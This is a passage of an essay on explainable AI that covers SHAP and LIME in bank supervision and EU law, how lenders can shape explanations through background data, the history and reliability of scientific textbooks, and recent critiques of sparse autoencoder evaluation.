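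Bank supervisors face a similar problem. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, discusses how regulators could respond when banks use models that are hard to explain. In a comment on the paper, the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF lists weaknesses of SHAP and LIME but still advises banks to include "SHAP/LIME tests" in their independent reviews. The advice is consistent with those weaknesses because reviewers, unlike customers, can run the model to follow up an odd score.

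There is little evidence that firms chose these methods to comply with the law. *TRACE* describes a financial company that had SHAP and LIME available for a fraud model handling 50,000 transactions a day. When auditors asked why the model had refused a particular transaction, the team could not give an explanation it considered adequate. By the paper's measure, 23% of all decisions and 62% of those in the highest-risk category lacked an adequate explanation. But the measure doesn't come from any regulation. Half of it depends on how much of the prediction the top SHAP features account for, and another 30% on whether SHAP and LIME rank the features alike, though such agreement is weak evidence that either method is faithful.

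The paper also says that Article 13 of the AI Act has required explanations of individual decisions since August 2026. But that article has been postponed, and it covers the information developers give to companies that use their systems. A firm that relied on the paper might buy explanation software to meet a duty the article doesn't impose.

Technical standards could give a method more legal weight than guidance does. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Lawmakers cited delays to these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If a future standard listed SHAP as an adequate explanation, companies would have a legal reason to use it, and researchers who found a new fault in it would have to persuade a standards committee as well as their colleagues.

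### Explanations between opponents

Developers who use SHAP to look for a bug want the explanation to be right. A lender that has just refused someone may prefer an explanation that gives the applicant little to object to. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and two colleagues argued that most situations in which people request explanations are adversarial in this sense. Post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's purposes, they concluded, because they leave the company so much choice about what the explanation will be. (Bordt and von Luxburg later supervised the work by Günther and colleagues, so the legal and mathematical arguments come partly from the same people.)

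The choice of background data shows how much freedom a company has. Suppose the lender that uses g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 requires a score of 3/4 and refuses an applicant who has a clean record but no steady income. It could produce either of these explanations:

| Background data | Base value | Income | Record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| applicants without a steady income | 1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | 1/2 |

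Both rows are exact SHAP values for the same model and applicant. The lender could defend the second as a comparison with people in a similar position. But income scores zero in that row, although a steady income would have raised the prediction to 1 and secured the loan. If the feature were a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity, the same choice of comparison group could hide the reason an investigator most needs to see.

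Outsiders would struggle to detect such choices. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robi Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg on auditors who collect many predictions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. Auditors can need an enormous number of them, especially for models with many features, because each explanation applies only to a small region that may contain no other customer.

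The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets partly answers this objection, since a judge or regulator can check the explanation against information the company keeps secret. But someone has to bring a case first, and CK was still trying to enforce the 2019 decision more than five years later. Her case also shows that a company can give a misleading explanation without using any special method. The statement about equal weighting gave her no useful information about why she had failed the assessment.

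Benjamin Fresz and colleagues have compared European law with explainable AI in several papers. In 2024 they concluded that different areas of law need explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully provide those properties. The main gaps included correctness and estimates of how confident a reader can be in an explanation. On this view, a regulator would be wrong to approve one method for every legal purpose.

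An explanation can also be correct without helping a person challenge a decision. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Timo Freiesleben and others shows that post-hoc explanations are not enough for this. In the lending example, an applicant contesting a refusal might need to show that the data were wrong, that the lender had no good reason to use a feature, or that it treated a similar person better, and a score of −1/4 for income establishes none of these.

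This is a serious problem because the Court of Justice ruled that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC likewise insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

### Is a partial explanation better than none?

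The ICO's checklist reflects the more favourable view that an incomplete explanation is acceptable if the company is open about its limits. The GDPR similarly states that protecting trade secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information.

A partial explanation can help. Suppose a bank holds a hundred facts about a customer, and SHAP gives the largest negative score to a default that never happened. The customer knows which entry to correct first, even if the size of the score means little. If the method points to a harmless entry, the customer loses some time. The risk is greater when someone changes jobs because of an explanation, or doesn't challenge an unfair refusal because the reasons look sensible.

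The warning also has to be specific enough to prevent such mistakes, and a general statement that the explanation is incomplete would not be. A lender using SHAP could write that the scores compare the applicant with a chosen group and don't show what would have changed the decision. But a customer who read this would reasonably ask what would have changed it. The lender has the model, so it can usually answer that question without SHAP scores by running the model a few times on altered applications.

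The case for partial explanations is stronger for images. A patient can't sensibly ask what the model would have predicted if one patch of a scan had been brighter, so a doctor may have little to offer except a heat map and a warning about how to read it.

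## When should a field write its first textbooks?

A field's first textbook writers can start while researchers are still testing the methods, or wait until the results are more secure. Their choice also affects people outside the field, such as regulators, who may learn about a method from a book and never read the research papers. Since the 1930s, philosophers and sociologists have studied how textbooks affect a science. More recently, psychologists have counted how often psychology textbooks repeat contested results.

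### What a textbook changes

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, published a book in 1935 about how medical researchers had arrived at a blood test for syphilis. In his theory, as described in *Scientific Images as Circulating Ideas* (Mößner, 2016), researchers first present an idea in a journal, in cautious language, and ask their colleagues to accept it. If their colleagues accept it, it ends up in a handbook. Journal articles contradict each other, so a handbook's author can't just add them up. The author has to select results and arrange them according to a plan, which then guides new research.

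Ludwik Fleck wrote in a 1936 essay that a textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*). Guidotti and colleagues did this on a small scale when they listed the deliberately bad wolf classifier from the LIME paper as a real case.

Fleck nevertheless thought a discipline needs people who do this work. Researchers at the front of a field produce provisional claims, and someone with a wider view has to choose the useful ones and make them fit together before a new generation can learn them. Mößner points out that Fleck's 1935 book doesn't explicitly discuss textbooks for teaching, so it applies more directly to surveys.

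In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers in an established field share a paradigm, an achievement they accept as a model for further work. His chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* describes how training changes what people see. A student looking at a contour map sees lines on paper, while a cartographer sees a terrain. Training can also change how people see heat maps. A beginner sees a coloured blur over a photograph, but Bau tells students that the fuzzy maps from Grad-CAM are often good enough to understand "where the network is looking". Students who learn to see the blur this way may forget that someone has to test whether that interpretation is true.

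In the *Introduction* to the same book, Kuhn calls the aim of textbooks "persuasive and pedagogic" and warns that they give a poor picture of how research works. Authors rewrite them after each scientific revolution, and the new versions conceal that it happened. But Kuhn was writing about books that record finished achievements. In 2018 researchers had barely begun to test SHAP, so the people who wrote the first books on explainable AI had to guess which methods would last.

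In 1972 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton defined codification as the consolidation of empirical knowledge into compact theories that depend on one another. They saw an advantage in it for young people, who can quickly learn the theories of a highly codified science such as physics and soon make important contributions. In a less codified field they first have to master a mass of separate facts, so experience counts for more.

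Publishing surveys and textbooks doesn't codify a field in this stricter sense. A chapter can cover LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP without a theory that connects all three. Students still benefit from learning about the tools. But physics students also learn laws that let them recognise an impossible result, and explainable AI has few such laws.

### How long contested results stay in print

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and concluded that the situation had made the guards cruel. Critics have objected that the guards may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted, and that the study may have attracted unusual volunteers. *Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks* (Griggs, 2014) examined 13 introductory textbooks. According to PsyPost, 11 discussed the experiment,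 five without criticism and six with very little. *The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks* (Bartels, 2015) also found minimal coverage of the problems in a sample of 14 books. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) says that most textbook authors have ignored the criticisms.

Griggs suggests that authors may lack space, may not know about the criticism, or may find Zimbardo's replies convincing. An author can reasonably side with Zimbardo, since a criticism isn't a refutation, but students should still learn about the dispute.

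Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have been disputed for longer. His participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Critics began publishing objections in 1964, but Griggs and Whitehead, in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, report that a "Milgram-friendly" trend developed in textbooks from the 1960s to the 1990s, with little or no mention of the objections. Most students therefore did not encounter the criticism during those thirty years.

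Two studies looked at a wider range of topics. Ferguson, Brown and Torres (2018), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, found many factual errors in 24 leading introductory textbooks. Brown and Ferguson later compared 16 textbooks from 2018 with 18 from 2023 on 11 topics that psychology professors had named as badly covered. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, describes the results as mixed. Coverage of video game violence improved, but coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity became more biased. Textbook authors also increasingly left out troublesome topics instead of correcting them, which removes the error but doesn't warn students who come across the claim elsewhere.

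The study has weaknesses. Only 34 of 393 professors answered the question about badly covered topics, and two professors did all the scoring. Brown and Ferguson also already believed that textbooks covered topics like video game violence poorly, and some of these topics are still controversial. They report in their abstract, reproduced in Stewart-Williams's *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, that errors remained common even after researchers had clearly identified the problem. The findings on Zimbardo and Milgram support the same conclusion and depend less on who is right, because those studies looked mainly at whether a book mentions the criticism.

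Some textbook authors recognise the problem. When the Association for Psychological Science asked several of them how psychology had changed, James Kalat asked whether people had noticed "the inertia of introductory textbooks". Copying may be one cause. Strasburger, in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, complains that textbook authors and researchers copy from textbooks, and that lecturers take most of their material from them.

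Even a well-known criticism may not stop an error from spreading. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these articles, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it. Three papers are too few for a general estimate, but they show that a criticism can be cited often without being accepted.

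New editions don't guarantee new content either. *Presentation of the obsolete drug reserpine in three German-language pharmacology textbooks* reports that one of the three, which comes out every year, had identical pages on reserpine in its fourth and sixth editions, and again in its seventh and ninth.

Most of this evidence comes from large commercial textbooks in old fields. A free online book on a narrow subject can change faster, as Molnar's did when he added LIME's disadvantages within months.

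### Reasons to write early and reasons to wait

An early textbook helps people enter a field. Without one, newcomers have to find the important papers themselves, work out which words mean the same thing in different papers, and guess what everyone else already knows. The common terms in a textbook also help experienced researchers. If one group calls an explanation "faithful" when it matches a model's outputs, and another when it matches the model's reasons for them, the two can argue for years when they differ only in their definitions.

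Textbooks also help critics. Someone who finds a fault in a method has more reason to publish it if thousands of students are learning the method than if the method is obscure and few people would read the paper. Inclusion in textbooks may therefore have prompted some of the criticism of LIME and SHAP, and a field that waits for critics before it writes any textbooks could wait a long time.

The main argument for waiting is that students tend to take what they learn first as settled. They may then choose a method for its reputation, as some of the practitioners who preferred SHAP did. Researchers can correct each other at the next conference, but a bank's compliance officer who adopted a method from a book may never hear about the correction.

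### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them for any field. One newcomer enters the field each year. A textbook saves each newcomer 6 months of searching through papers. But a share s of the book is wrong, and newcomers who learn from it before the authors correct it lose time in proportion, up to 24 months if everything in it is wrong. The authors publish after d years and correct all the errors r years later. Over a period of H years, the total saving in months is

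```
6 × (H − d)  −  24 × s × (r or H − d, whichever is smaller)
```

Waiting gives researchers time to find errors before publication. Suppose they will later overturn 30% of a book written now, 15% of one written in two years, and 5% of one written in five years. The table shows the total saving over ten years and over four.

| Book appears | 10 years, corrected after 2 | 10 years, corrected after 5 | 10 years, never corrected | 4 years, corrected after 2 | 4 years, never corrected |
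|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 45.6 | 24.0 | −12.0 | 9.6 | −4.8 |
| in 2 years | 40.8 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| in 5 years | 27.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a ten-year period, the best time to publish a textbook depends on how quickly its authors make corrections. If they take two years to make corrections, they should publish now. If they take five, they should wait two years, and if they never correct anything, they should wait five.

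If the field has only four years to be useful, a book that appears in five years will be too late to help. But a short deadline isn't always a reason to write now. Each newcomer who learns from the uncorrected first book gains 6 months and loses 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 months, so the field would be better off without it. The loss exceeds the gain whenever more than 6/24, or 25%, of the book is wrong. If researchers later overturned only 15% of a book written now, writing it now would be the best choice, or tied for best, in every column.

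The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the field, such as borrowers who get bad advice, which is a reason to wait. It also leaves out a reason to write now, which is that an early book may attract critics and so speed up corrections. And 24 × s months may understate what a student loses by learning something false. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an experiment in which serving teachers read refutations of common misconceptions about education. The refutations worked at first, but their effects disappeared within a month, and the teachers still intended to use methods based on the misconceptions. A corrected textbook may therefore help new students much more than those who learned from the original.

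### Remedies

In this calculation, faster corrections are always worth having when the first book contains many errors. *International dissemination of evidence-based practice, open access and the IACAPAP textbook* says textbooks are often partly out of date by the time they are published. It praises a French medical encyclopaedia that updated a few chapters every year for subscribers. Readers of an open online book can also find corrections in its changelog, but only if the author lists withdrawn claims there as well as new chapters.

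Someone other than the author could check whether an open book is up to date. *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?* (Jeffery, Navarro and colleagues, 2012) compared the treatment advice on 200 topics from four online medical textbooks with research published since each topic's last update. A similar check in explainable AI would quickly find a chapter on saliency maps that cites no criticism from after 2020.

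Teachers could also cover evaluation before methods. Bau teaches most of the saliency methods before the critique. If a course reversed this order, students might spend the first week comparing a heat map with the output of an edge detector, randomising a network's weights, and running an explanation method on a formula they can already read. They could then test any method they met later, including one invented after the course. But researchers can overturn tests too, and they have already revised the parameter-randomisation test more than once.

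Authors can also mark how well each claim is established. This takes little effort and keeps the overview that newcomers need. Because the effects of refutation faded quickly in the experiment with teachers, it's probably better to label a claim as doubtful when students first meet it than to correct it later. Authors still have to choose the labels, so some of the subjective judgement that Fleck described remains, but readers can at least see it.

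Another option is to publish a reader, a collection of original papers, instead of a textbook. The papers keep their cautious wording and openly contradict each other. Newcomers then have to do more of the work themselves. Suppose a reader saves them only 3 months each, but they treat as settled only 5% that later turns out to be wrong. If it appears now and nobody ever corrects it, the saving over four years is

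```
3 × 4 − 24 × 0.05 × 4 = 7.2 months
```

This is more than a textbook saves if it is written two years from now (4.8 months) or written now and never corrected (−4.8 months). Over ten years the reader saves 18 months, far less than the 45.6 months saved by a textbook that appears now and is corrected after two years. So a reader makes most sense for a field that has little time and can't count on quick corrections.

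A list of open problems gives newcomers even less help with the basics, but it ages better. If someone solves a problem on the list, a student who reads an old copy wastes some effort but doesn't learn anything false.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is a younger branch of the subject. Its researchers try to work out what the parts inside a network compute, instead of scoring the inputs. One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. With x for the activations of one layer,

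```
z = ReLU( E x + b )              a long list of numbers, nearly all zero
x̂ = D z + c                      the reconstruction of x
minimise  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|
```

Each entry of z is a latent, and each column of D is a direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). The latents sum to 7 with two directions and 5 with one, so the penalty favours the single direction. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate the latent for (0.6, 0.8) and try to describe what they have in common. But both solutions rebuild the activations exactly, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the network uses that direction.

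Trenton Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable latents in a small language model, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. By 2024 researchers had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* had appeared by March 2025.

Researchers tested SAEs on randomised networks much earlier in the method's history than they had with saliency maps. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer networks, and the interpretability scores clearly separated them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other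 examples activated the latent. For the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of copies with random weights. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

The latents in random and trained networks were different, although the average scores didn't show it. In random networks, they tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which may mean they represent more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to criticize the metrics.

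One possible reply is that the random network may preserve much of the structure of the text that passes through it, and the SAE may describe that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and a reviewer of the original sanity checks had made a similar point about networks that act as edge detectors. SAEs have also passed a randomisation test on chess-playing networks, where Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, where a rare word often corresponds to a particular idea.

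In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four kinds of SAE on these lists. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another kind, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200. The choice of SAE can therefore matter a great deal, at least on artificial data.

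They then compared ordinary SAEs, on real language models, with SAEs whose training they had restricted. In one version they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move no more than about 37 degrees from their random starting points. According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing means changing latents so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

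The close match on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen version, in which training can still change the directions considerably. With completely fixed directions, causal editing scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one comparison explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore helped on both measures. The probing result is more worrying. Probing checks whether a single latent can detect a concept such as positive sentiment, and at one setting completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

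They call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They also cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs generalised poorly to new tasks or did badly in applications. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds in its subtitle that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. If two SAEs work equally well but find different features, a researcher can't assume that either set belongs to the network.

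The timing resembles that of the first surveys of explainable AI. Heap and colleagues released their paper in January 2025, only two months before the survey of SAEs, which left little time to cover it in the survey. In 2024, Bau's course moved from saliency maps to the meaning of individual neurons, with linear probes planned for a later chapter. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, trained to detect a particular concept. Students who know about probes can compare SAEs with this much simpler method.

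Evaluation-first teaching alone would not have protected students of SAEs. A teacher who followed that advice in 2024 would probably have taught the usual measures, such as reconstruction and interpretability scores, and by 2026 researchers had shown that good results on them prove little. It would have been safer to teach students to run every measure on a randomised version as well. Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps in 2018, and the same idea exposed the weakness of the SAE measures. A first textbook on mechanistic interpretability could start there and then mark its claims about SAEs like this:

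| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs can reconstruct most of a layer's activity | well supported | explained variation of about 0.85 |
| People or language models can describe what activates many latents | well supported | but often also true of random networks |
| A high interpretability score shows that the network learned the feature | refuted | Heap and colleagues' random networks |
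| SAEs recover the features the network uses | open | poor recovery on artificial data, with exceptions |

Students who learned about SAEs from such a table in 2026 would have less to unlearn if the method failed. If the field has only a few years to be useful, its researchers could publish the table now with a collection of the papers it is based on, and write the full textbook once they can correct it quickly.
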